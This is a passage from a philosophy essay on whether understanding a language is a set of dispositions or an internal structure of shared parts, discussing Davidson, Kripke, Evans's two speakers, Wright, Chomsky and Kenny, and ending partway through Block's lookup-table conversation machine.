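This also explains how a speaker can understand a new sentence. She has never heard "The dentist's parrot is under the ironing board", but she has heard the words and the construction in other sentences. In the small language, "Ann sleeps" and "The mother of Bob sings" together contain every word and use both rules. A learner might not be able to work out the rules from those two alone, since the sentences also fit other rules. But she could learn everything she needs to understand the remaining sentences without hearing most of them.

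*Davidson on learnable languages* (1978) argues that Davidson never showed that we need a theory with a finite base of primitives to explain how people learn a language or understand new sentences. Hertzberg (2007) raises a different doubt in *How do sentences do it?*, asking what kind of claim we are making when we say that we understand sentences because we understand their words.

Hertzberg argues that if the claim is a scientific hypothesis, something ought to count as evidence against it. The obvious counterexample would be a person who understood many words but none of the sentences made from them, but it is hard to see what her understanding of the words would amount to. He suggests that the claim looks necessary only because it is empty. We can say that a child has learned the word "dog", but this describes what she can now do with sentences and does not explain how she came to do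 it. She learned by taking part in conversations, before anyone could teach her the meaning of a word as such.

I think Hertzberg is right about words if the only evidence that someone understands a word is how she handles sentences that contain it. But a claim about standing parts is not empty in the same way. Suppose an injury left a speaker of the small language unable to understand "Ann sleeps" but still able to understand "Ann sings", "Bob sleeps" and all the rest. That would count against the theory that her understanding of "Ann sleeps" depended only on parts she used for the other sentences. Hertzberg does not deny that there is machinery of some kind, and says his argument is not about it. But his doubt does show that we cannot learn from Davidson's argument what the machinery is. Davidson's argument gives us a reason to think that a speaker reuses what she has learned, but not that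 she has one part for each word in the dictionary.

### Idioms and refrigerators

Idioms fit this picture less well. A foreigner who knew the words "kick" and "bucket" and all of English grammar would still not know that "Bob kicked the bucket" can mean that Bob died. She would have to learn the idiom separately, so understanding it requires a standing part that the words and grammar do not supply. On Davidson's view, the idiom is one more primitive.

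But even idioms involve a good deal of sharing. Someone who has learned this one also understands "Ann will kick the bucket" and "The dentist's parrot has kicked the bucket", because the idiom combines with names and tenses much as an ordinary verb does. Premise 4 is closest to true for fixed formulas such as "How do you do?", which hardly vary. A speaker may well have a separate entry for each of these, but a finite brain can store them all, because there are not many and she has to encounter each one before she can use it.

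Sentences depend on context in different ways. The word "I" refers to different people when different people use it, but a hearer needs only one rule to understand it, which is that it refers to whoever is speaking. Other cases depend on much more than vocabulary. Hertzberg gives the example "The new refrigerators will be arriving tomorrow." A customer who hears it from a salesperson might decide to come back the next day. A worker who hears it from the store manager should start clearing a space. If a gangster says it to one of his men while they are planning a robbery, it calls for yet another response. And if a stranger says it in the street for no apparent reason, the hearer may know every word and still have no idea how to take it.

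Storing a response for each sentence would now require storing one for each combination of sentence and situation, which is even less plausible. The role of the situation also means that words and grammar are only some of the parts a hearer uses. The worker in the shop draws on what he knows about deliveries and his own job, and he would use the same knowledge if the manager had just pointed at the calendar.

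Grammar may also leave open how the words go together. Hertzberg discusses a Latin epigram that the French statesman Jacques Turgot wrote about Benjamin Franklin. The obvious translation is that Franklin snatched lightning from the sky and the sceptre from the tyrants, but the grammar also allows the reading that he snatched both from the sky for the tyrants. A reader chooses the first because it makes sense, especially if she knows about lightning rods and the American Revolution.

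Davidson himself moved in this direction. In "A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs", a later essay that Hertzberg discusses, he argued that a hearer starts with expectations about how a speaker uses words and adjusts them as the conversation goes on. The title comes from Sheridan's character Mrs Malaprop, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". An audience that laughs at the line has understood her despite the usual meanings of her words. Davidson concluded that there is no boundary between knowing a language and knowing one's way about the world. If so, the set *P(s)* for an ordinary remark may include a large and untidy part of what the hearer knows. This complicates the theory but does not support the critic, whose objection requires parts that sentences do not share.

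### Kripke's complaint about finite dispositions

According to the Ziff objection, speakers would need more dispositions than their brains could support. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke argued that speakers have too few dispositions for dispositional theories to work. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he presented this as Wittgenstein's argument "as it struck Kripke". He did not claim that Wittgenstein would have approved of his version.

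Suppose Mara has never added numbers as large as 57. We ask her for 68 + 57 and she says 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because she has always used "+" to mean "quaddition" rather than addition. Quadding *x* and *y* gives *x* + *y* if both numbers are less than 57, and 5 otherwise. All her earlier answers fit both rules. What fact about her makes it true that she meant addition?

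The dispositional answer is that Mara was always disposed to say 125 if anyone asked her for 68 + 57. That rules out this version of quaddition, but Kripke had another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the second version agrees with addition for all numbers small enough for the person to have any disposition to add them, and gives 5 for the rest. Some numbers are so long that Mara would die before she finished reading them, so nothing she is disposed to say can show that she means addition rather than this second version of quaddition. The problem is like that of the language in which every sentence of more than a million words means that snow is white.

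The trouble is that Mara's dispositions don't cover enough of addition. As Guardo points out in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein’s Monster*, the trouble isn't quite that she has only finitely many, since she could have infinitely many dispositions concerning "+" that all had to do with small numbers.

The most popular reply is that Mara has all the dispositions she needs if we look at the steps of a sum rather than the whole. Podlaskowski (2012), in *Simple tasks, abstractions, and semantic dispositionalism*, traces it to the philosophers Simon Blackburn and Neil Tennant, the latter of whom credits Jon Cogburn with the idea. According to Blackburn, the answer that counts is the one Mara would accept if she repeated her usual procedures often enough, whether or not she is disposed to repeat them that often. Tennant suggests testing her on any short stretch of a calculation. If a column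 in the middle of a sum contains 7 and 5, and the column to its left contains 6 and 1, she should write 2, carry the 1, and then write 8. This holds whether they are the second and third columns or the two-billionth and the next.

Jared Warren's version, which Guardo sets out, distinguishes three kinds of disposition. A person may have a simple disposition to answer 2 + 2 immediately, and a complex disposition to reach 3,997 by working through the columns of 1,091 + 2,906. With very long numbers, she has only a composite disposition, which means that for each step of the procedure, she is disposed to do that step correctly. Guardo imagines a man who adds so slowly that he would die before reaching the fourteenth column of a fifteen-digit sum, yet he is disposed to add the 1 and the 3 in that column.

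This is the adding machine example again, with the 200 rows as the simple dispositions. Podlaskowski thinks the reply is on the right lines but has two gaps. One is that adding a single column is different from adding all the columns in the right order. A person with almost no memory and constantly wandering attention might add each column correctly and still be unable to add ten-digit numbers. Likewise, all of us can add single columns but none of us could complete a sum with a trillion of them.

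The other gap is that some tasks can't be broken into steps small enough for a person to take. In a proof, anyone who accepts two sentences may join them with "and" in a single step. But nobody can take that step if one of the sentences is a billion words long.

Podlaskowski's solution depends on a distinction between idealising and abstracting. To idealise Mara is to imagine that she has different traits, such as an unlimited memory. There are many ways to do this, and in some of them she might go on to quadd. We could choose the right one only by assuming that she means addition, which is what we were trying to establish. To abstract is to leave a trait out of the description. A physicist can describe how a pendulum swings without mentioning its temperature or pretending that it has none. Podlaskowski argues that limits of memory and attention are likewise irrelevant to what Mara means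 by "+", so we can ignore them and read her meaning off the dispositions that remain.

This works well for the adding machine because the table is separate from the places that hold the digits, so we can add more places without touching the table. It is less clear that people are built this way. Podlaskowski considers that the brain might be a network in which the same connections determine both how much a person can remember and how she adds. We could not then ignore the limits on her memory and keep the way she adds. He replies that research on mental arithmetic has found separate subsystems for calculation and memory. That may be so, but the reply to Kripke then depends on how a person's internal parts are arranged, and not only on what she is disposed to say.

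Guardo finds Warren's version of the reply promising but does not think it saves dispositional theories of meaning. People are also disposed to make mistakes, such as calling white things red in certain lighting, and he argues that these theories offer no satisfactory way to tell which dispositions count.

The dispositional theory of understanding is in a somewhat better position than these theories of meaning. Kripke wanted a fact about Mara that would fix the right answer for every pair of numbers, however large. A theory of what she understands only has to cover sentences short enough for her to follow, though that limit is vague. If the composite dispositions turn out not to settle what longer sentences mean, that is a problem for a theory of meaning.

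### What is left of the objection

Any difference in what a speaker would do must come from somewhere, as a critic can still insist. But a modest stock of standing parts, used in different ways, can account for these differences, so it does not follow that a finite brain would run out of room. The novelty of most sentences does not refute the dispositional theory either.

But the defence relies on shared parts, which are not in the theory. Someone with a separate entry for every sentence could have the same dispositions as Mara, and according to the theory she would have the same understanding. The theory doesn't explain why a person who forgot the word "parrot" would stop understanding thousands of sentences at once, or why a person who learned it would begin to understand thousands that she had never heard. Shared parts explain both. A critic who gives up premise 4 can therefore object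 instead that the dispositions are only symptoms and that the understanding is in the parts.

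## Two speakers with the same dispositions: Evans on tacit knowledge

A critic who thinks that understanding lies in a speaker's internal parts needs to show that two speakers could respond alike and still differ inside. In *Semantic theory and tacit knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans explained how this could happen, using the example of a language so small that one can list all its sentences.

### One language and two theories

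The language has ten names, "a" to "j", and ten predicates, "F" to "O", which describe things as "is bald" does in English. Every sentence joins one predicate to one name, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" to Harry, while "F" means bald and "G" means happy. So "Fa" means that John is bald, and "Gb" means that Harry is happy.

A theory of meaning for this language has to give the conditions under which each sentence is true. It starts from axioms, basic statements used to derive the others. The simplest theory, which we can call the list theory, has a hundred axioms, one for each sentence. One axiom is that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald, and another is that "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.

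A second theory has only twenty-one axioms. Ten give the references of the names, and ten more give the conditions under which each predicate applies to something. The last is a joining axiom, according to which a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to. The meaning of "Fa" now takes a few steps to derive:

1. "a" refers to John.
2. "F" applies to a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
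3. "Fa" is true if and only if "F" applies to whatever "a" refers to.
4. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.

The list theory and the 21-axiom theory give the same result for "Fa" and for the other ninety-nine sentences.

Lisa and Wanda are two imaginary speakers. Lisa has a separate entry in her head for each sentence, so her mind is organised as the list theory describes. Wanda has a standing part for each word, and she combines two of these parts whenever she hears a sentence. If we showed them John and said "Fa", they would both agree or both disagree, depending on his hair. We could test them on all hundred sentences in any situation without finding a difference. We therefore can't tell from their dispositions to respond to the sentences which theory describes which speaker, because both theories predict all of those responses correctly.

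### Quine on grammars with the same output

The philosopher W. V. Quine had already raised this problem for whole languages. As Johnson and Lepore explain in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, his argument begins with the logical point that if a language has one finite grammar, it has infinitely many, which all produce the same sentences with the same meanings. A linguist who credits speakers with unconscious knowledge of one grammar therefore has to explain why she chose it rather than another.

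Quine distinguished between a grammar that fits a speaker's behaviour and one that guides it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* illustrates fitting with a cyclist going round a corner. Complicated equations describe her movements correctly, but she doesn't need to know them to keep her balance. An adult who learned English by memorising textbook rules would be guided by them, because she would use those particular rules to work out what to say. Native speakers are harder to classify, since they have never memorised a grammar and mostly can't state one. Quine insisted that if one grammar guides such a speaker and another with the same output does not, the difference must have something to do with her "dispositions to behave in observable ways in observable circumstances."

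Johnson and Lepore point out that this challenge can be read as two different questions. The first is whether there *could* be evidence for one grammar over its equivalents. This is easy to answer, because we can imagine a world in which people under hypnosis write down the grammar they use. The second is whether there *is* such evidence for real speakers, which is much harder to answer. Evans's example mainly helps with the first question, though it also gives researchers an idea of what to look for.

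### Evans's twenty states

Evans proposed that the two theories make different claims about causes. If a speaker tacitly knows the list theory, she has a hundred separate states, each of which explains her response to one sentence. If she tacitly knows the 21-axiom theory, she has twenty states, one for each word. Two of these states help to explain her response to any given sentence, and each state helps to explain her responses to ten sentences. Wanda's state for "a", for example, is partly responsible for how she takes "Fa", "Ga", "Ha" and the seven other sentences containing "a". She has these states all the time, even when she is asleep, unlike the passing states she goes through while she listens.

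Evans defined each piece of tacit knowledge as a disposition. Wanda tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if she is disposed to judge correctly the truth conditions of sentences that combine "a" with a predicate she tacitly knows. For example, if she tacitly knows that "F" means bald and hears "Fa", she will judge that it is true if and only if John is bald. Her tacit knowledge of "F" is a similar disposition to judge sentences that combine "F" with a name she tacitly knows.

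This alone would not distinguish Wanda from Lisa, who makes the same judgements. But Evans said that he meant "disposition" in a "full-blooded" sense, in which ascribing a disposition means ascribing an underlying state that causes the responses. The philosopher Martin Davies, who developed Evans's account, later dropped the appeal to dispositions and identified tacit knowledge with the underlying state itself.

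Crispin Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, argues that Evans's definitions are circular. The definition of knowing a name mentions knowledge of predicates, and the definition of knowing a predicate mentions knowledge of names, so nobody could understand either definition without already understanding the other. Wright concedes that our ordinary idea of understanding a word has the same feature, but he thinks that a proper account of a disposition should specify what it is a disposition to do, and when.

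The circle does not seem fatal, because we can describe all twenty of Wanda's states at once. She has one for each word, and whenever she hears a sentence, the states for its two words jointly cause the correct judgement about when it is true. This description does not mention tacit knowledge or require us to define names before predicates or predicates before names.

### Learning a word and losing one

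Evans thought we could find out whether a speaker was like Lisa or like Wanda by watching how she gains and loses the ability to understand sentences. We can arrange the hundred sentences in a grid, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate.

Suppose we teach a beginner every sentence in the row for "a" and every sentence in the column for "F". That makes nineteen sentences, since "Fa" is in both. She has now met every word in the language and could have worked out what each one contributes by comparing the sentences. If she is like Wanda, she will understand the other eighty-one sentences as soon as she hears them, but if she is like Lisa, she will need a separate lesson for each.

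Adding a new word is an even simpler test. Suppose we add an eleventh name, "k", and explain that "Fk" means that Mary is bald. Wanda will now understand "Gk" and the eight other new sentences without further help, while the only new sentence Lisa will understand is "Fk".

Forgetting or injury would also affect the two speakers differently. If Wanda lost her state for "a", she would lose the ten sentences in that row and keep the other ninety. If she lost her states for both "a" and "F", she would lose nineteen. Lisa could lose any one sentence and keep the rest. If she lost ten at random, the chance that they would make up a complete row or column is about one in 870 billion, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred and only twenty of them do so.

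This kind of evidence can also reveal arrangements between the two. A speaker might have one standing part for each predicate, with a separate entry for each name inside it. She would lose a whole column if her part for "F" were damaged, but no damage to a single part could make her lose a whole row. If we taught her that "Fk" is about Mary, she would still have to learn what "Gk" means. She uses some of the same parts for different sentences, but not as many as Wanda does.

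How a speaker learns sentences and how she loses them can support different conclusions, because they are evidence about different times. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a comparison with training wheels, which a child may need to learn to ride a bicycle but later takes off. A speaker might work out what all hundred sentences mean from their words, store each result separately, and then forget the words. She would learn sentences as Wanda does but later lose them as Lisa does. So what a speaker understands after her first lessons is good evidence of how she learns sentences, but not conclusive evidence of what she relies on years later.

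Evans mentioned two other sources of evidence, physiology and how speakers perceive the structure of a sentence when they hear it. He thought that if we had a full physiological explanation of comprehension, we could "simply see" which theory was correct. Wright objects that we would already need the evidence of learning and loss to decide which physiological theory to accept. He is probably right about where the research would have to start, because nobody could recognise a patch of brain as the state for "a" without knowing that it makes a difference to sentences containing "a".

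Evans describes the kind of observable difference Quine asked for. Lisa and Wanda have the same dispositions to respond to the hundred sentences, but they have different dispositions to acquire and lose those dispositions, and we can observe the difference after a lesson or an injury. Wright complains, however, that philosophers who construct theories of meaning have relied on their own intuitions about what sentences mean and used no data about how people acquire and lose language. He argues that this would be a strange way to construct these theories if Evans were right about what they are for.

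### Davies and the extra axiom

Davies developed Evans's account in a 1987 paper whose title includes the question of whether a five per cent difference can matter. According to the blog post *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), he considered a third theory besides Evans's two. It has the usual ten axioms for names but no joining axiom, because each predicate axiom also covers how the predicate combines with a name. The axiom for "F", for example, is that a sentence joining "F" to a name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald. The third theory therefore has twenty axioms, compared with the twenty-one in Evans's theory with a joining axiom, and one axiom in twenty is five per cent.

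Wright had noticed that Evans's own account is also one state short, since it requires twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms. A speaker who has the right states for the names and predicates is already disposed to put them together correctly, so the axiom for joining names to predicates has no further state to describe. But the 21-axiom theory does not work without that axiom. Wright took this to show that Evans had not explained what the axioms of his theory describe. Another possibility is that Evans's twenty states fit the 20-axiom theory better than the theory he chose.

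If the difference between twenty and twenty-one axioms is real, there ought to be some evidence of it. Loss of understanding is not a very good test. A speaker with a separate joining part would lose all hundred sentences if that part failed, but people can lose all their language for many other reasons. Davies suggested looking instead at how speakers revise what they understand.

Suppose the community begins to use these sentences to talk about the previous day, so that "Fa" now means that John was bald yesterday. A speaker with one joining part can adjust all hundred sentences by changing that part once. A speaker whose joining instructions are spread over ten predicate parts has to make the change ten times. We could teach each of them the new use with "F", "G" and "H", then see how they take a sentence with "I". The first speaker will take it to be about yesterday, and the second will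 take it to be about today. A clever person might notice the pattern in the first three predicates and deliberately apply it to the fourth, so we would want to know how she took the sentence before she had time to think about it.

Revision also helps with a more worrying case from Davies. He imagined a speaker who, like Lisa, stores all hundred meanings separately. Her memory cells form a ten-by-ten block and need two kinds of nutrient to survive, one flowing, say, along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to the first row fails, she forgets every sentence containing "a". If the supply to the first column fails, she forgets every sentence containing "F". She loses sentences in the same pattern as Wanda, even though she has only a list.

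The calculation about bad luck no longer applies here, because her entries don't fail independently. The case also exposes a weakness in the rough definition of *P(s)*, the set of standing parts whose removal would spoil the response to a sentence *s*. The tube that feeds the first row belongs to that set for ten sentences, so the definition counts it as a shared part. But the tube, like a battery, keeps the ten entries working and has nothing to do with John.

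Davies thought the problem was that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells. Suppose John and Harry swap names, so that "a" now refers to Harry. Wanda can change one state, and all ten sentences containing "a" will be about Harry. The speaker with the memory block must rewrite ten cells, and her nutrients will not help her do it. She would also fail the earlier learning test unless someone had filled the block in advance, since feeding empty cells puts no information in them.

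*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that the revision test may not be enough. Davies has tied the causal structure more closely to the information than Evans did, but perhaps someone could invent another strange mechanism that passes this test too. We would then still lack an account of what makes a structure informational rather than merely causal.

We could try to build such a mechanism by adding a device that monitors the memory block and, whenever someone rewrites one cell in a row, alters the other nine to match. When "Fa" changes from "John is bald" to "Harry is bald", the device must change "John is happy" to "Harry is happy", replacing John but keeping happiness. To do this, it must treat each entry as having parts and keep track of which part the row has in common. The speaker would then contain much of the structure that the memory block was supposed to lack. This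 suggests that the more tests a fake has to pass, the more it will resemble the real thing, though it doesn't prove that no fake could pass every test.

Davies later stated the requirement in terms of a "causal common factor". Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that a system meets this requirement when a single mechanism takes it from input to output in every case that shares a pattern of meaning. Wanda's state for "a" is such a mechanism for the ten sentences about John, but a system that has memorised each input with its output lacks one. Budding agrees that the two kinds of system may be indistinguishable from their behaviour, but adds that researchers can directly alter part of an artificial network and see which outputs change.

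### Wright's challenge

Wright accepts that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he doubts that it supports a theory about what words mean. Suppose we discover that a single state helps to cause a speaker's responses to all ten sentences containing "a". Evans would credit her with tacit knowledge that "a" refers to John. Wright asks why we should not keep the list theory and simply add the claim that her responses to the ten sentences depend on one physical state. The list would still give the meaning each sentence has for her. We could add such a claim for each of the twenty words without saying what any name refers to.

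Wright also suggested that the causal structure might be sensitive only to the forms of words, not their meanings. The philosopher Alexander Miller replied that a theory required to yield the right meanings for sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever terms it uses. That is reasonable as a point about what to call the theory, but someone who preferred the list with added causal claims could say that it yields the right meanings too.

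A more direct way to answer Wright is to compare what the two descriptions predict. Both predict that the ten sentences will be lost together. But if the state for "a" changes, the causal claim predicts only that the speaker's responses to the ten sentences will change, while the axiom also predicts how. If she now takes "a" to refer to Harry, "Fa" will mean to her that Harry is bald, and "Ga" that he is happy. The same difference appears in learning. Someone who adds only that "Fk" and "Gk" depend on one state can predict that a learner who masters "Fk" will respond in some way to "Gk". To predict that she will take "Gk" to mean that Mary is happy, he has to add that the state contributes Mary to each sentence.

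By then he has more or less restored the axiom. So Wright's challenge is strong against anyone who relies on loss alone, but weaker against someone who also considers what speakers do with new and altered words. It is still useful to know that one of a calculator's circuits adds, even though we could describe the whole calculator in terms of its physical parts, just as we could describe everything about a speaker in terms of neurons if we knew enough about them.

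### Whether tacit knowledge is knowledge

Whether tacit knowledge should be called "knowledge" is a separate question. Evans did not think it was the same sort of thing as ordinary knowledge or belief. Wright explains why with the example of a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. Saying that the rat believes the food is poisonous means only that the rat got sick and now avoids the food. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can keep it from her family, feed it to them, or take a little each day to build up resistance, depending on what else she believes and what she wants.

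Wanda's tacit knowledge that "a" refers to John is more like the rat's state. She can use it only to work out what sentences mean, and it is hard to think of a desire that would make her use it for anything else. Johnson and Lepore describe an example from the philosopher Stephen Stich, which we can adapt to Wanda. Suppose she tacitly knows the joining axiom, and a wealthy theorist promises her a million dollars if that axiom is true of her language. If she knew the axiom in the ordinary way, she would conclude that she was about to be rich. She can't draw this conclusion, because her tacit knowledge doesn't combine with her other beliefs.

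Jane Heal (1994) raises a different worry, that Davies's requirements may be too easy to meet. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, she asks us to imagine a person who has a spare heart inside her and unconsciously runs experiments on it. When she wonders what will happen to a man who has climbed three flights of stairs, the spare heart receives suitable inputs, and the answer "120 beats per minute" pops into her mind. The size, layout and muscle of the spare heart each affect a whole family of her answers, just as the axioms of a theory of hearts would. If an illness altered one of these features, the answers that depended on it would change together and the others would stay the same. Heal argues that this person therefore has a tacit theory of the heart by Davies's standard.

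Heal admits that the spare heart differs from tacit knowledge of language in some ways. For instance, we can't easily make sense of its owner forgetting part of her theory. But the example shows that a causal structure can match the structure of a theory without anything we would naturally call knowledge of the theory. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* takes a similar view of language. Evans, Davies and their critics have made it less arbitrary which theory we ascribe to a speaker, but she may have no grasp of its concepts and no use for it as a reason, so the post concludes that tacit knowledge isn't knowledge at all.

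Some philosophers still defend the stronger view. Waights Hickman (2020), in *(Implicit) Knowledge, reasons, and semantic understanding*, argues that competent speakers really know facts and principles about meaning, even though they can't state many of them. She starts from the idea that a person can act on a fact, or be guided by it, only if they know it. She argues that speakers choose how to say things as well as what to say, and that facts about meaning are among their reasons, so they must know those facts. She also thinks Evans was wrong to hold that such knowledge serves only one purpose.

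This is plausible for many words. A person who chooses "thrifty" over "stingy" in a job reference is clearly using what she knows about meaning, and she has reasons for doing so. It is less obvious that a speaker has such reasons for following the joining axiom, which she has probably never thought about and has no alternative to. Perhaps speakers know, in the ordinary sense, what many of their words mean, and have only tacit knowledge of how the words combine. The causal difference between Lisa and Wanda does not depend on what we call it.

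### The information and the procedure

Wright suggested his own way to connect theories of meaning with real speakers, using the example of homing pigeons. A pigeon can find its way home from a place it has never visited. To explain this, a theorist might write a program that takes in whatever the pigeon can sense and calculates which way it should fly. Biologists would then try to discover how the pigeon's body carries out such a program. Nobody would have to suppose that the pigeon believes anything about navigation. Similarly, a theory of meaning might be a program for getting from the structure of a sentence to its meaning, and scientists would have to find out how people carry it out.

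Wright adds that the physical states embodying the program's information need not match its axioms one to one. This relaxes Evans's demand for one state per word and avoids the puzzle about the twenty-first axiom. But as Wright admits, we still need to know what it is for a system to *embody* a piece of information.

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke specified more exactly what a theory of this kind could describe. The vision scientist David Marr had distinguished what a system computes from the algorithm, or step-by-step procedure, it uses. In 1986 Peacocke proposed a level of explanation between these two, concerning the information the algorithm draws on. Waights Hickman notes that Peacocke also regarded states of tacit knowledge as falling short of belief, and she considers his view similar to Davies's.

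The hundred-sentence language shows why this middle level is useful. When Wanda hears "Fa", she might first identify John and then ask whether he is bald. Another speaker might start with baldness and then look for the person it applies to, and a third might process both words at the same time. These are three different algorithms, but each draws on the information that "a" refers to John and that "F" means bald. Lisa instead draws on the information that "Fa" means that John is bald, which she has stored whole. Speakers with the nutrient-fed memory also draw on meanings stored for whole sentences, even though their sentences disappear in neat rows and columns.

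This gives a partial answer to Quine. Some grammars differ only in the order of their steps or in how a theorist writes the axioms, so we don't need to find the one true grammar among infinitely many. Evidence from learning and revision might show that a speaker uses information about individual words, and a psychologist could reasonably call that a discovery about her even if those other questions stayed open.

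### How far the example goes

Both of Evans's speakers are possible. Lisa's list has only a hundred entries, and plenty of people have memorised longer ones. So a speaker can respond correctly to every sentence in a language even if the mechanisms behind her responses share no parts. To find out whether they do, we need evidence about how she acquired those responses or how they change.

The example is small, but it bears on English because a list of sentences grows much faster with vocabulary than a theory with an axiom for each word and one for joining them. A language with *n* names and *n* predicates has *n*² sentences, so the list needs *n*² entries, while the theory needs only 2*n* + 1 axioms. When *n* is two, the list is shorter, with four entries against five axioms. When *n* is ten, it has a hundred entries against twenty-one axioms, and when *n* is a thousand, a million against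 2,001. It is therefore very hard to believe that any human speaker of a large language is like Lisa.

But we can rule out a list because we know roughly how long people live, how much they can remember, and how few of their sentences they have met before. We don't learn any of that from their responses. An observer who knew nothing about how a speaker had learned her language, or how much she could store, could not rule out a list just by checking that she responded correctly to a million sentences.

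## Whether understanding is the ability or the structure behind it

Suppose we looked inside a speaker and found that she used a list with a separate entry for every sentence. Someone who thinks understanding is an ability could call this a surprising discovery about how she understands. Someone who thinks understanding lies in the internal structure could say she had never understood at all. Both could accept everything Evans said about learning and loss, so that kind of evidence won't settle their disagreement. Philosophers have instead imagined cases in which the ability or the structure seems to be present without the other.

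### An ability that nobody can use

The American linguist Noam Chomsky described one such case in 1980, and Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, follows the dispute it started. A man who knows English suffers a brain injury. It leaves the language centres of his brain intact, but he can no longer use them to speak, follow what others say, or even think in English. Later the effects wear off and he recovers his English without any lessons or contact with the language in the meantime. Chomsky thought the man clearly knew English all along, even while he couldn't use it, and concluded that knowing a language is not the same as being able to use it.

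The British philosopher Anthony Kenny agreed that it is natural to say the man still knew English, but thought it just as natural to say that the man kept the ability to speak English and was temporarily unable to exercise it. The man must have kept the ability, Kenny argued, because he was going to speak English again without relearning it. According to Kenny, our concepts of knowing English and of being able to use it are vague in the same cases, and the example does not distinguish them.

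Chomsky replied that this was a verbal manoeuvre, because the man had lost his ability in the normal sense of the word. He argued that Kenny had invented a second sense of "ability" and given it all the properties of knowledge, so it followed trivially that knowledge was an ability. Chomsky added that Wittgenstein, whose work inspired Kenny's view, had blamed philosophical confusion on this sort of departure from normal usage.

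Tsohatzidis defends Kenny with the example of a sleeping football player, who can't play while asleep. Nobody would say that he loses his skill every night and regains it every morning without training. So Kenny draws on an ordinary distinction between having an ability and being able to exercise it. The patient's injury prevents the ability from being exercised without removing it, just as packing around a glass keeps it from breaking without making it less fragile.

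Kenny's reply does, however, make it harder to explain the ability without mentioning internal structure. Imagine a second patient whose injury destroyed his English, so that he would have to learn it again from the beginning. While both men are silent, only the first has the ability, and Kenny explains this by what the first man will do later. But the first man might die the day before he would have recovered, and whether he knew English during his illness can hardly depend on that. It seems to depend instead on whether he would have spoken English if the blockage had gone away, and he would have, because the necessary structures survived. A follower of Ryle could accept this conditional and leave science to explain why it is true. Anyone who wanted to find out which of the two silent men still knew English would have to examine their brains.

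Tsohatzidis also offers his own counterexample to Chomsky. A child of English-speaking parents suffers a brain injury a few weeks after birth. The child is never able to use any language in speech, comprehension or thought, and dies on its tenth birthday. Tsohatzidis says that this child obviously never knew English, even if a post-mortem showed that its language centres were as well developed as anyone else's. He argues that Chomsky must either say that the child did know a language or admit that we can't describe such knowledge without mentioning use.

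This case is less damaging to Chomsky than it looks, because it is unclear how the child could have acquired English in particular. Nobody is born knowing the word "parrot". If the child took in nothing that its parents said, Chomsky can agree that it did not know English. The case counts against Chomsky only if the child's brain had somehow stored English words and grammar, so that the child would have started speaking fluently if the blockage had lifted on its birthday. But then it is much less obvious that the child did not know English. Kenny's reply would also apply, since we could say that the child had an ability it never got to exercise.

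The cases of the patient and the child therefore suggest that the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Neither case supports Chomsky's stronger view that speakers have a grammar represented in their brains that helps cause what they say. Tsohatzidis notes that connectionist models, networks of simple units loosely based on neurons, can behave in ways that fit a set of rules without using any representation of the rules. Both cases also concern people who have the structure but can't use it. A better test of the ability theory would be something that could do everything a speaker does but had the wrong internal structure.

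### A machine with every conversation on file

The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He was arguing against a theory of intelligence, but by "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, and something with no thoughts presumably understands nothing.

The theory grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block objected that the test makes intelligence depend on how gullible the judge is. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk in private to a program he had written. The program was about two hundred lines long and imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out words such as "father" and "everybody" and returning a stock question.

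Block therefore replaced the judge with a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" to include people who are paralysed or who would rather seem stupid. This is close to Kenny's distinction, so Block had already allowed his opponents the reply that worked against Chomsky. He also granted, for the sake of argument, that somebody could define "sensible" without mentioning intelligence.

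The machine that meets this definition works as follows:

1. The designers fix a length for the conversation, such as an hour of typing. There are only so many keys, and a person can press only so many of them in an hour, so the number of possible conversations is finite.
2. A very large team goes through them and keeps those in which everything the second party types is sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might ask themselves what a particular person would say. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha, whose nephew has sat her down at a teletype to answer silly questions.
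3. The team records all these conversations on tape.
4. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types the second sentence of that conversation.
5. When she types again, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, picks one, and types the fourth. It carries on like this until the hour is up.

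Each entry is a whole conversation, so the machine's replies can fit the context. If the interrogator types "Is it still there?", the sensible answer depends on what she and the machine have already typed, and the machine has a different entry for each possible beginning.

The machine will therefore have a sensible reply to anything, and according to the definition it is intelligent. Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that two systems could have exactly the same actual and potential behaviour while only one was intelligent, because they produce that behaviour differently. He calls this doctrine psychologism.

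Someone might object that typing is only a small part of what a person like Mara can do when she understands "The dog is under the table." She can also bend down and look. Block answers by extending the method to a robot. He imagines Martians whose eyes take a series of pictures made of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. There are only finitely many such pictures, so only finitely many series of them could arrive in an hour. In principle the team could record a suitable movement for each series, and the robot would walk to the table and bend down at the right moment only by looking up entries.

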